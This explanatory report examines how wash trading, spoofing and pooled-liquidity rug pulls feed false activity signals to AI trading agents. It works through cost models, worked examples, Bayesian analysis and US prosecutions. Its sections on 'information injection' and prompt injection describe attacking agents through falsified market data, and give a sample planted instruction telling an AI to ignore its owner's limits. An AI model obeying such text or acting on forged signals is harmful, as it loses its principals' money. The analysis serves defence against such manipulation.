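# Fake Trading Volume, Liquidity and Popularity as an Attack on AI Agents

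## Activity signals and the agents that read them

Faking trading activity is an old form of market manipulation. Someone makes an asset look more heavily traded than it is, and other people buy it as a result. AI agents are a newer target. They are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent that trades, shops or installs software usually reads numbers that show how much others trade, hold, download, rate or pay for something. These numbers are activity signals, and a manipulator can fake most of them.

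Suppose an agent has $5,000 to invest in crypto tokens. Its owner has told it to consider only tokens with over $1 million of trading in the past day, and to keep any order below 1% of that day's trading. It finds a token quoted at $0.001 with $1.5 million of trading. The cap is therefore $15,000, so the agent spends its full $5,000. But the only market for the token is a pool holding $20,000 and 20 million tokens, and nearly all the day's trading came from the token's creator, who bought from the pool and sold back to it hundreds of times. The agent's order pushes up the price, and it pays an average of $0.00125 per token, 25% above the quote. The creator then sells 4 million tokens he had kept back and receives $5,000. If the agent then sells its tokens too, it recovers about $3,330.

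Nobody broke into the agent, and it obeyed both of its rules. Each rule used volume as a stand-in for something else.

### Volume, liquidity and wash trading

Volume is the amount traded in a period, in units or in money. Liquidity is how much someone can trade at once without moving the price much. Slippage is the difference between the price quoted before an order and the average price the order gets. In an honest market, volume and liquidity tend to rise together because traders go where they can trade cheaply, so people treat one as a proxy for the other. However, volume measures only past trades, not how much the market can absorb now.

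The source of liquidity depends on the kind of market. Stock exchanges and the big crypto exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and moves on to more expensive ones, so the quantity on offer near the current price determines the slippage. An automated market maker is instead a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that holds a pool of two assets and computes a price from the amounts in the pool. In the common constant-product design, the product of the two reserves stays the same after every trade, ignoring fees. If the pool holds x dollars and y tokens, a buyer who pays d dollars receives y·d/(x + d) tokens. The average price then exceeds the quoted one by the fraction d/x, which depends on the size of the trade and the pool's dollar reserve but not on trading volume.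 For a $5,000 purchase from a pool holding $20,000, this fraction is the 25% figure given above.

Wash trading is buying and selling without a real change of position, to raise recorded volume. In US law, *7 USC 6c*, which covers futures, options and swaps, prohibits transactions "commonly known to the trade as, a wash sale", along with fictitious sales and trades that record a price that is not "true and bona fide". The statute leaves the meaning of "wash sale" to market usage, and exchanges define it in their rulebooks. Under CME Group's *Rule 534*, which binds traders on the largest US futures exchanges, a wash trade requires both a wash result and the parties' intent to produce it. A wash result is a purchase and a sale of the same instrument at the same or a similar price for accounts with the same or common beneficial owners. For stocks, section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act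 of 1934 bans trades that leave beneficial ownership unchanged when the purpose is to create a false appearance of active trading.

Wash trades are hard to detect mostly because a price chart doesn't show ownership or intent. The intent requirement also protects some honest firms whose records look suspicious. A market maker lawfully quotes both a buying and a selling price to earn the difference, and it also opens and closes positions within seconds. Unlike a wash trader, it deals with other people and can lose money when the price moves against it.

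Regulators have long described the harm of fake trading as misleading information. Aitan Goelman, then head of enforcement at the US futures regulator, said in 2014 that wash trades "provide misleading signals to the market", in a statement quoted on Finextra, a financial technology site. According to the same post, apparent activity draws in trading algorithms as well as people, so machines were acting on false volume well before language models began trading.

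### Who can see who traded

A centralised exchange is a company that matches trades on its own computers. It usually publishes each trade's price, size and time, but not the accounts involved. The company knows which account was on each side and often holds identity documents for the owners. Outsiders, including any agent reading the exchange's data feed, can test whether the trades statistically resemble real trading, but they cannot check whether one customer sold to himself. The public record of US stock trades also omits the accounts.

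A decentralised exchange, usually an automated market maker, is a market whose trades settle on a public blockchain. Every trade carries the address of a wallet, a blockchain account that can hold and trade assets. Anyone can trace which wallet sent money to which, and so look for circular trading directly, but outsiders can't see who controls each wallet. Opening a wallet takes no identity check, and one person can control thousands of them, so a token with 3,000 trading wallets may have 3,000 traders or only one. Accounts that one party runs while posing as independent participants are called Sybil identities.

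*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto investment agents, could not establish whether software or a human had initiated a given trade, even for agents with public wallet addresses, because the chain recorded the trade but not who or what initiated it. Wash trading presents a similar problem. The chain doesn't show whether the wallets trading with each other have a common owner, so investigators have to infer it from funding patterns and timing.

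### Where the numbers enter an agent's work

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides a financial agent into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. Activity signals can enter at any layer, and the damage differs by layer.

Activity signals first affect an agent when it chooses what to look at. No agent examines every token or stock. It starts from a ranking of the most traded, or a filter with a minimum volume, and whatever falls below the cutoff never reaches the model, however good it is. (Yu and his co-authors' token survey similarly began with AI-tagged projects that had recorded trading volume.) Brokers now sell agents help with this step. Robinhood (2026), the US retail brokerage, announced paid data sources for its agents that include an options service with "unusual activity spotting" at $30 a month and a "Viral Stocks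 Detector" built on social chatter at $8 a month. These products may be good, but they also direct an agent's research towards whatever looks busy, which is what a manipulator would want.

Next the agent judges the asset. High volume suggests that many people have bought it, and presumably some of them checked it first. Traders also commonly give a price rise more weight when volume is heavy, and a language model may do the same because its training data includes a great deal of their advice.

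Finally, false volume can inflate the size of an agent's order. Capping an order at a share of daily volume limits slippage when the volume is real, but false volume raises the cap. In the case of the $5,000 purchase, the same volume figure let the token through the filter and then set the limit on the order, so the owner's two safeguards were in effect a single one.

What the model receives at each step is fairly standard. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write the usual trading agent as a function:

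π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m is a snapshot of the market on a given day: opening, high, low and closing prices, volume, and technical indicators, which are statistics computed from past prices and volumes. The text x comes from news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analysts' commentary. The agent outputs an action α (buy, sell or hold), a quantity q, and two prices at which to close the position, one to take a profit and one to limit a loss. The paper's own test agent is 130 lines of Python that make a single call to a small OpenAI model.

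Real agents often fetch these inputs by calling tools, and many do so over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside services. In ElizaOS, an open-source framework for crypto agents that Yu and colleagues examined, components called providers insert wallet balances, price feeds and conversation history into the model's prompt. The model picks an action, such as swapping one token for another, and other components then update its long-term memory. A wrong conclusion about a token could presumably stay in that memory after the trade is over. A little money produces a lot of volume in the markets for small memecoins, tokens whose prices depend on jokes and attention. ElizaOS's developers told the researchers that they had aimed at these markets, hoping to combine social sentiment, on-chain data and private information before the wider market reacted.

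None of these designs requires a volume figure to come with information about who did the trading, so the model may have to interpret a bare number such as "1,500,000".

### How many agents trade

Robinhood is the best documented case. In May 2026 it began letting customers connect outside AI agents to dedicated accounts. The Information reported more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers in total. On 29 September Robinhood said that over 150,000 customers had agentic accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per customer per day, most of which are very unlikely to be trades. The Information had found that customers used the accounts largely to experiment, and that some used them mainly for research.

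The amounts involved are small so far. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors on 27 October that customers held over $250 million in agentic accounts, according to a Chinese-language transcript of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the company's platform, and an average of about $1,700 for each of 150,000 customers. Tenev pointed out that the accounts start empty, so customers chose to move all of this money into them.

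Robinhood now also offers agents inside its app, without outside software. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The "millions" in the title are people who will be able to use the feature. Robinhood's announcement that day described it as "coming soon", and a month later Tenev called it live but early. Customers must approve each trade by default, but they can switch this setting off.

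Other brokers limit agents more tightly or in different ways. Interactive Brokers (2026) connected client accounts to Anthropic's Claude on 1 June, and a second release, on 28 July, extended this to nearly any tool that supports MCP (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Wang and Saxena list the firm beside Robinhood in the wave of retail agentic trading, but its agents only draft trades. "Instructions never become orders automatically," according to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* page. Public (2026), a smaller US brokerage, began rolling out agents on 31 March that watch markets and trade on a customer's written instructions. The company stresses that an agent acts only as the customer has defined, according to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*. An agent that follows its instructions can still be manipulated through activity signals.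 If a customer writes "buy when volume doubles", anyone who can double the volume can trigger the purchase.

Trading agents are harder to count in crypto. Yu, Zhao and Sui found 1,035 projects that presented themselves as AI agents for trading or investment in decentralised finance, and looked closely at ten, chosen for their size and variety. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled funds. The rest gave advice, ran simulations or moved money between interest-bearing schemes. Two of the three had published holdings of about $139,000 and $42,000 at the end of November 2025. The survey left out bots that people run on their own machines, so it is a poor guide to the total number. It is also a year old, but there are probably still more projects that call themselves trading agents than projects that trade.

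My reading of these figures would be too strong if it treated them as a measure of safety.

The brokers' agents mostly have access to widely traded stocks, where faking volume is expensive, while the crypto agents hold less money but in markets where faking it is cheap.

### False evidence and injected instructions

Most research on attacking AI agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as a command. In the $5,000 case, this might be a token description that tells any AI reading it to ignore its owner's limits and buy. False volume contains no command. The agent still follows its owner's original instructions, but it acts on false evidence. Wang and Saxena call this information injection. They describe it as an attack on the data plane, the material that the agent's policy exists to act on, whereas prompt injection attacks the control plane (the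 system prompt, the agent's role, its choice of tools).

The same researchers, Wang and Saxena (2026), make a similar distinction in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a broader review of 15 academic trading systems. They put manipulation of market data and news in one class, and attacks on the agent's own prompts, tools and memory in another.

The distinction matters because defences against planted instructions do little against false data. A filter that searches incoming text for hidden commands will not flag a false volume figure. Training a model to stick to its owner's goal helps it resist a planted order to abandon that goal, but false volume works on an agent that is faithfully following the goal "buy what is liquid". In the *Fake News, Real Crashes* experiments, prompt injection changed 14% of decisions on average, while fabricated news changed 62%. Human approval also helps less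 against false volume. A customer may well reject a purchase that breaks his own rules, but a purchase based on false volume comes with a sensible reason, and a customer who checks that reason will probably look up the same false number.

How far those experiments apply to fake volume depends on how the falsehood reaches the agent. Wang and Saxena's attacker has no capital and can only post text, so the falsehood enters through x. They exclude spoofing (placing orders one means to cancel) and similar tricks, which they treat as attacks on the exchange's mechanics rather than the agent's reasoning. A wash trader works through the exchange but still affects the agent's reasoning through m, the market snapshot. This takes some money, but the falsehood consists of real transactions, so an accurate data feed will report it without error.

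## How false activity is produced and what it costs

Most false volume consists of real trades, so someone has to pay for it. The cost ranges from almost nothing to a few per cent of the volume, depending mainly on the market's fees and who receives them.

### Wallets that trade with each other

In the simplest wash trade, one account is both buyer and seller. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, has blocked such self-trades since April 2023, so a wash trader there needs at least two wallets. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume to wash trading and traces several schemes trade by trade.

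A Polymarket "Yes" share pays $1 if an event happens, and a "No" share pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who buys one of each through two wallets gets their dollar back whatever happens, and can trade the shares between the wallets in the meantime. On 16 November 2024, two wallets called MAY175 and MAY176 sold the same 7,291 "No" shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, at 98.3 cents a share. These trades added about $645,000 to the market's volume and tied up roughly $14,500. Then a stranger's order got between theirs, and MAY176 bought its next 7,291 shares from the stranger instead of MAY175. The pair now held twice as many shares as planned and had to sell the surplus.

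Other groups use more wallets. In one triangle, the first wallet bought 63,000 "Yes" shares while a second bought the matching "No" shares. The second wallet sold its shares to a third, which traded with the first to close both their positions. After two minutes none of the three held any shares, but the market had gained 189,000 shares of volume. Sirolly and colleagues also traced a chain of 985 trades in which 16 wallets passed 95 shares between them. The chain began with a purchase from the market and ended with a sale back to it, so it never formed a closed loop. The largest clusters contain tens of thousands of wallets that trade almost entirely among themselves, which inflates the number of traders as well as the volume.

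The price of a wash trade is fairly arbitrary, since the same person pays and receives it. One group bought "No" shares at 94.9 cents and sold them at 98.4 cents within two minutes, with no outside trades in between. The wallet on the other side lost as much as the seller gained, but a price chart would show a rise.

Polymarket also reports volume as the number of shares traded, with a dollar sign in front. When a share costs a tenth of a cent, $1,000 buys a million shares, and selling them to one's own second wallet adds "$1,000,000" to the reported volume. An agent that read that figure as dollars would overstate the money involved a thousandfold. Sirolly and colleagues found a sharp increase in trading at prices below one cent from January 2024.

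On centralised exchanges, outsiders can't see whether a pair or a cluster of accounts is producing the fake trades, but they may see a burst of trading. *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* (Fabre and Muni Toke, 2025) looks for one tactic in little-traded cryptocurrencies, in which many fake trades within a short time raise both the volume and the pace of trading while the price hardly moves.

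### Invented trades, false liquidity and small purchases

A centralised exchange can report volume without any trading by adding invented trades to its public data. It can do this because outsiders can't check the trades against customers' accounts.

Spoofers create false liquidity by placing orders they mean to cancel. An agent that estimates its slippage by adding up the offers near the current price will count these orders as real. Exchanges generally charge for completed trades, so a cancelled order costs nothing, although in a fast-moving market the order may be filled before the spoofer can cancel it. Spoofers also risk prosecution. In June 2026, a hedge fund founder was facing five years in prison for spoofing (Appel, 2026, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison*).

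The liquidity in an automated market maker may be real but belong to one person. *From Viral to Void* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) describes the most common version of a rug pull, a scam in which a token's creator abandons it and keeps the buyers' money. The creator sets up a pool that pairs the new token with an established coin, waits for people to buy, then withdraws nearly everything. Song and colleagues write that the token's price falls to almost zero. In the usual pool design, however, a withdrawal takes both assets in proportion, so the quoted price doesn't change, but holders can't sell at it.

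Suppose the creator in the earlier $5,000 case owned the whole pool. After the agent's purchase, the pool contains $25,000 and 16 million tokens. The quoted price is about $0.00156, so the agent's 4 million tokens appear to be worth $6,250. The creator then withdraws 99% of the pool. The quoted price stays the same, but the agent would now get only $240 for its tokens. Even if the agent had read the pool's reserves correctly before buying, it would still have lost almost all of its $5,000.

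In a small pool, a little money also moves the price a lot. If a constant-product pool holds x dollars, a purchase of d dollars multiplies the price by (1 + d/x)², ignoring fees. A $500 purchase from a pool that holds $500 therefore quadruples the price and the token's market value, which websites calculate by multiplying the price by the number of tokens. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, call this tactic liquidity pool-based price inflation.

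The survey covered 34,988 memecoins, of which 707 more than doubled in price over three months. Of those, 82.6% showed signs of artificial growth. That figure is hard to interpret because the signs include concentrated ownership, which can make manipulation easier but doesn't prove it. Among the successful coins that later went through a rug pull or a similar scheme, 62.9% had earlier wash trading or price inflation. I would not read this as evidence that faked coins are more likely to end badly, because signs of artificial growth were so common among successful coins in general.

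Some rankings count trades or buyers instead of money, so repeated small purchases can push a coin onto a front page cheaply. People inflate download counts in much the same way. The leaders of Saitama, a crypto company worth $7.5 billion on paper at its peak, allegedly began with this method in July 2021, using Telegram to coordinate small purchases from many wallets. One of them, Russell Armand, wrote there that the aim was to "create an illusion of massive buys and new holders" (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation*, 2024).

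### The cost model

A wash trader on an order book is both the buyer and the seller, so he pays the exchange's fee twice. Let V be the volume he produces, counting each trade once, and let f be the fee on each side as a fraction of the trade. His cost is about

C = 2fV + L

where L is what he loses when outsiders intercept his trades. At a fee of 0.1% a side, $1 million of volume costs $2,000 plus L. At zero fees it costs only L.

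The trader gets back the money he trades with, so it isn't part of the cost. He reaches $1 million in volume after 200 trades of $5,000. Employees of ZM Quant, a firm that US prosecutors accuse of selling fake volume, told a prospective client that the firm traded perhaps ten or twenty times a minute. At that pace, 200 trades take between 10 and 20 minutes.

Interception losses can be tiny. Polymarket charged no trading fees during the period that Sirolly and colleagues studied. A cluster of 200 wallets with names beginning "MAY" traded 116 million shares there for a combined loss of $57.86, or about 50 cents per million shares. This is only one cluster, and the dollar value of its trades was lower than the share count, but it gives some idea of how cheap volume becomes without fees. Such clusters usually lose money overall, which makes sense if strangers mostly step in when the price suits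 them. Fake volume should be cheapest in quiet markets, where strangers step in less often and where it makes up the largest share of what an agent sees.

In an automated market maker, the wash trader trades against the pool and pays one fee per trade. If the pool charges 1%, $1 million of volume costs about $10,000, half of what the order-book formula gives at the same fee rate. His purchases push the price up and his sales push it back down, so if nobody else trades in between, he loses only the fees and the blockchain's transaction charges.

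However, the pool's fees go mainly to whoever supplied its liquidity, so a creator who owns the whole pool gets most of them back. This could decide whether the scheme in the $5,000 case makes money, since that example ignored fees. At 1%, the creator's $1.5 million of volume would cost $15,000 in fees, and he took only $5,000 from the agent. He would need several more victims to make a profit, unless he owned the pool.

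Some tokens also charge their own transaction fees. NexFundAI, a token that the FBI created for an undercover investigation, was advertised as charging three fees of 1% on every transaction. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2024) against ZM Quant, one fee went into an investment fund, one went to the token's holders and one was used to destroy tokens. If the fees applied to wash trades as advertised, $1 million of volume would have cost an outsider about $30,000. An issuer who controlled the fund and held many of the tokens would have recovered much of that.

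### Who gains

Wash trading is profitable when the reward per dollar of volume exceeds the cost per dollar. On an order book, that cost is 2f + L/V. The reward depends on who is doing the wash trading.

Some traders fake volume to earn rewards. Crypto platforms often hold airdrops, in which they give free tokens to past users, and many people expect the amount to depend on how much they traded. Suppose a platform will divide $1 million of tokens in proportion to volume and charges each side of a trade 0.1%. These traders pay both sides' fees, so they can profitably add volume until the total approaches $500 million, when each dollar traded earns 0.2 cents and costs 0.2 cents. If there are no fees, they are limited only by what they lose when other traders intercept their orders. Sirolly and colleagues suggest that the hope of an airdrop motivates much of the wash trading on Polymarket, which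 confirmed in October 2025 that it would hold one.

A token's issuer usually needs to reach some threshold, and further volume may be worth little to him. Exchanges and data sites set minimum volumes for listing a token, and some exchanges waive their listing fees if volume is high enough, according to the founder of MyTrade, another firm that sold fake volume. Falling below a minimum can be just as important. In May 2023 an exchange warned the issuers of SaitaRealty, a token related to Saitama, that low volume might lead to its removal. The SEC alleges that ZM Quant then raised the volume from almost nothing to billions of dollars a day within 24 hours. (The complaint also mentions "quadrillions of individual trades", which presumably means tokens, since no exchange could process that many trades.)

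An agent's volume filter is another threshold of this kind. If it requires $1 million of trading in the past day, an issuer who trades with himself and pays a 0.1% fee on each side can meet it for $2,000 a day. He profits if the agents and people who then find the token spend enough on it. Issuers often keep a large part of a token's supply at launch, and they can't turn it into money until outsiders want to buy.

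Exchanges benefit from ranking higher on comparison websites, and inventing trades costs them almost nothing. The evidence that they do it for this reason is indirect. Cong and co-authors conjectured in 2023 that exchanges inflate their volume to climb the rankings, and Amiram and co-authors later found that estimated wash trading is higher where exchanges face more competition, as Sirolly and colleagues report. This finding fits the conjecture, but exchanges could also be tolerating wash trading by customers whose fees and volume they want.

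Hired firms earn a monthly fee whether or not the token succeeds. They call themselves market makers, but in crypto the issuer often pays them directly, which gives them a reason to produce whatever volume the issuer wants. Some firms also profit by selling tokens to the buyers they attract. MyTrade's founder, Liu Zhou, told a prospective client that "we have to make [the other buyers] lose money in order to make profit."

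### The US cases against firms that sold volume

Zhou's prospective client, NexFundAI, was an FBI operation. Agents set it up in 2024 as a company that supposedly invested in young AI businesses, with a website and a token that traded on Uniswap, a decentralised exchange. People posing as its promoters then looked for sellers of fake trading volume.

MyTrade offered wash trading through an online dashboard, where clients entered the daily amount they wanted on each exchange under the heading "Volume Support". An employee of another firm, CLS Global, explained that its algorithm traded with itself from several wallets so that the activity would look natural, and admitted, "I know that it's wash trading". CLS Global's dashboard divided a token's total volume into "CLS volume" and "external volume", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Agrees to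 Plead Guilty* (2025). Clients could therefore see how much of the volume came from CLS, which outsiders have to estimate.

The SEC alleges that ZM Quant generated about $4,600 of artificial volume in NexFundAI over about nine hours beginning on 31 May 2024, or 83.6% of the token's trading in that period. All other trading came to only about $900, so a few thousand dollars of artificial trades was enough to make most of the volume fake.

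On 9 October 2024 prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies, including the firms MyTrade, CLS Global, ZM Quant and Gotbit. They called these the first criminal charges against financial firms for wash trading in crypto. The authorities seized over $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down bots that had been wash trading about 60 coins. The SEC filed civil suits over some of the same conduct.

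Three of the four firms have since settled the criminal side:

- Zhou pleaded guilty in October 2024. MyTrade had to switch off its bots permanently and state on its website that volume support is illegal wash trading, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Founder of Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “MyTrade” Pleads Guilty to Market Manipulation* (2024). It had been serving dozens of clients.
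- CLS Global pleaded guilty and had to pay $428,059. It also received three years' probation, during which it may not take part in US crypto markets, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"* (2025).
- Gotbit pleaded guilty, forfeited about $23 million and had to close. A judge sentenced its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, to eight months in prison in June 2025. He had described his wash trading code in an interview in 2019, and clients went on to pay the firm tens of millions of dollars, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation* (2025).

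The charges against ZM Quant remain allegations.

The SEC has meanwhile pulled back. It obtained a final judgment against CLS Global in April 2025, according to the SEC's *CLS Global FZC LLC* (2025). But a year later it voluntarily dropped its wash trading cases against five defendants, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. ZM Quant Investment Ltd. et al* (2026). In July 2026 it proposed a settlement with Gotbit, with injunctions barring the firm from further violations and from taking any part in issuing or trading securities. The SEC's *Gotbit Consulting LLC a/k/a Gotbit Hedge Fund and Fedor Kedrov* (2026) mentions no fine. The injunctions will probably change little, since the criminal sentence had already shut the firm down.

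Federal prosecutors in California accused 10 foreign nationals of crypto wash trading. On 1 May 2026, a judge sentenced one of them, a 26-year-old employee with a "relatively minor role", to time already served and ordered him to return to India, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Crypto 'Wash Trading' Co. Employee Ordered To Self-Deport*.

The cost model should also include legal risk, though it is hard to quantify. Gotbit sold fake volume for six years before anyone was arrested, and investigators caught MyTrade and CLS Global by posing as customers. That tactic doesn't work against a creator who wash trades his own token from his own wallets, because he isn't selling a service that the FBI could pretend to buy.

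## What volume tells an agent, and how false volume misleads it

False volume would be harmless if sensible traders ignored volume, but they have good reasons to read it.

### Why volume is worth reading

If a share price rises 5% in a morning, one trader may have bought heavily on a rumour, or hundreds of well-informed people may have bought. The price reflects how optimistic the buyers were, but not how much they knew. In 1994, Blume, Easley and O'Hara modelled this problem with traders who receive signals of varying quality about an asset's worth. An outsider knows neither the signals nor their quality and can't work out both from a single price, but volume gives him a second number to use. *Volume and information revelation* (2019) explains that traders in such models use past volume to judge the quality of informed traders' signals, which they must do to estimate what the asset will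 pay. Volume may also indicate how many traders are informed, which matters, according to Krause's *The information content of trading volume*, because informed traders compete for the same profits.

This reasoning assumes that each trader has money at stake. Someone who buys on a bad signal loses money, so heavy buying suggests that people trusted their information. A wash trader's gains and losses cancel out, so the trades carry no information about the asset.

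Even genuine volume is ambiguous. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), where language models traded, volume rose with disagreement among the agents. A busy market might therefore have many informed traders or just many who disagree.

### How forging weakens the evidence

Suppose an agent screens 1,000 new tokens, of which 200 are sound and 800 are bad. A sound token has high volume with probability g = 0.6 and a bad one with probability b = 0.1, since bad tokens sometimes attract real crowds. So 120 sound tokens and 80 bad ones have high volume. Before looking at volume, the agent should give any token a 20% chance of being sound. If the token has high volume, the agent should raise this to 120 out of 200, or 60%.

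Now suppose that a share q of the issuers of the other 720 bad tokens fake high volume. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier high volume is for a sound token than for a bad one, becomes

g / (b + (1 − b)q)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, here 1 to 4, by this ratio. Without forging, the ratio is 6 and the odds become 6 to 4, which is the same 60% probability as before. If half of those issuers forge, the ratio drops to about 1.09 and the probability to about 21%.

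| Share of issuers who forge (q) | Busy bad tokens | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a busy token is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 6.0 | 60% |
| 10% | 152 | 3.2 | 44% |
| 25% | 260 | 1.8 | 32% |
| 50% | 440 | 1.1 | 21% |
| 100% | 800 | 0.6 | 13% |

An agent that ignores q stays at 60% in every row. Its arithmetic is correct, but its figure for how often bad tokens are busy comes from a period or market with little forging.

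Even a little forging does a lot of harm here because bad tokens outnumber sound ones four to one. Once q passes about 56%, high volume becomes evidence against a token. Low volume also becomes less informative. A low-volume token has a 10% chance of being sound without forging, but an 18% chance at q = 0.5, because forging moves many bad tokens out of the low-volume group. An agent that ignores forging therefore also underrates honest projects with little trading.

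The example assumes that issuers of sound tokens never fake volume, but some probably do. If the issuers of half of the 80 quiet sound tokens had faked it too, a busy token would have a 27% chance of being sound instead of 21%, which is still far below 60%.

There is also no good figure for q, the share of assets that are bad. Sirolly and colleagues estimate that wash trading made up nearly a quarter of Polymarket's volume, but that is a share of trading rather than of assets.

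An agent can make an even larger error by counting the same forgery several times. Suppose it treats volume, the number of trades and the number of trading wallets as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 6. Its odds rise to 54 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But one person trading among his own wallets raises all three numbers at once.

### How false volume inflates an order

An agent that judges a token correctly can still lose money by buying too much of it. Suppose it sets each order at 1% of daily volume. The token has $100,000 of real volume, so the order should be $1,000. If a forger adds $900,000 of false volume, the order grows to $10,000.

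If the agent buys from a constant-product pool with $50,000 on its dollar side, increasing its order from $1,000 to $10,000 raises its slippage (the order divided by the pool's dollars) from 2% to 20%, before fees. The wash trades left the pool about as deep as before.

The cost in dollars rises much faster than the size of the order, because with a larger order the agent pays a worse price on a larger sum. If it spends $1,000, it gets tokens worth $980 at the quoted price, so it overpays by $20. For $10,000, it gets tokens worth $8,333 and overpays by $1,667, about 85 times as much.

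As in the $5,000 case, the agent loses more if the token's creator sells first. If the creator sells enough to bring the price back to where it started, the agent loses about $2,860 of its $10,000. With the $1,000 order, it would have lost $38 in the same sequence.

Traders often split a large order into small pieces, which saves money when other people's trades bring the price back between pieces. Real volume is a rough guide to how quickly that happens, so it makes sense to tie orders to volume. But if the only other trader is a forger who buys and sells in equal amounts, ten $1,000 purchases from the pool cost as much as one $10,000 purchase.

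Volume that nobody had faked misled a trading program in this way on 6 May 2010, the day of the US "flash crash". A large fund company set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion. It was programmed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. According to the regulators' joint report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), high-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts and then began selling. In about three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their holdings by only about 2,000. The algorithm reacted to the higher volume by selling faster.

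Soon the firms were mostly trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The algorithm finished selling in 20 minutes. The same fund company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that also considered price and time.

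The firms were separate businesses trading with each other, so this wasn't wash trading. But it affected the algorithm similarly, since nearly half of the volume at the worst moment involved almost no lasting purchases. The CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* warned that automated selling can quickly erode liquidity, "especially if algorithms use volume as a proxy for liquidity". A forger who found an agent with a similar rule would need to fake volume for only a few minutes.

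### Why forging grows, and what limits it

The share q depends partly on the agents themselves. The more money follows a signal, the more it pays to fake it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a simple model of this. A reader sees a number x and puts a weight β on it when deciding how much to give the party that produced it. That party's natural number is η, and it can add a false amount a. Doing so gains it βa and costs a²/(2mγ), where m measures how easily anyone can fake the number and γ how good this particular party is at faking. The best choice is a = mβγ, so the reader sees

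x = η + mβγ

The false amount doubles if readers double the weight, and shrinks as faking becomes more expensive. In the model, the fees and interception losses of wash trading would be part of that expense.

Skill at faking (γ) varies, so a high x might come from a popular asset or from a skilled forger. Putting more weight on x makes the two harder to tell apart. If everyone were equally good at faking, a reader could subtract the same amount from every x and lose no information.

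Readers can notice this and adjust. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a reader who has only seen honest data uses a weight of 1. After forging starts and he re-estimates, the weight might settle at 0.7. They show that he would do better to commit to an even lower weight, perhaps 0.6, because that discourages some of the forging. Only a reader big enough to affect forgers' behaviour gets this extra benefit. One agent with $5,000 is too small, but 100,000 agents built on the same model, with the same habits, might be big enough.

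How far forgery spreads among the 1,000 tokens depends on whether buyers take q into account. Suppose all the buyers know q and buy a busy token only if its chance of being sound is at least 50%. With 40 forgers, 120 of the 240 busy tokens are sound. If any more issuers forge, the buyers stop buying, so a further forger would spend money on volume and find no customers. If the buyers instead ignore q, only its cost and the danger of prosecution limit forging, and it could spread to most of the 720. A mixture is perhaps more realistic, with alert buyers leaving and inattentive agents continuing to buy from the forgers.

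Simulations of spoofing suggest that some traders will keep using a signal even after others start to fake it. The simulations involve orders displayed on an exchange, not completed trades, so they are only an analogy for false volume. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) simulated markets with 28 or 65 traders, who could either learn from the order book or ignore it. A spoofer then kept a 200-unit buy order just below the best bid, in markets where real orders averaged 12 or 30 units a side. In the 28-trader markets, the traders who used the book lost 184 units of surplus in total, about 1% of the possible gains from trade, while those who ignored it gained 19.

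When the traders could change strategy, fewer read the order book, but some still did in most of the markets. Reading it remained worthwhile despite the spoofing, and total surplus was higher than in markets with no readers. Because some traders kept reading it, the market remained open to further spoofing, although the spoofer earned little from it. Buying low and selling high made an average of 206 with spoofing and 202 without.

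In the simulation, reading the order book was most popular when there were many traders, the asset's value was fairly stable and traders had poor information of their own. Buyers of new memecoins have poor information, but these coins are often volatile and thinly traded, so their market data may be a weak guide even when nobody has faked it.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated markets in which ten fast traders tried to predict prices from the balance of buy and sell orders. Their losses grew with the size of the spoofer's fake orders and then levelled off.

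Hiding from detectors also limits a forger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a 2020 finding by Wang and Wellman that a spoofer could adapt to evade successively better detectors, but its orders then became less effective. A wash trader may face a similar tradeoff, because slower and less regular trades look more natural but produce less volume per day and leave more time for strangers to intervene.

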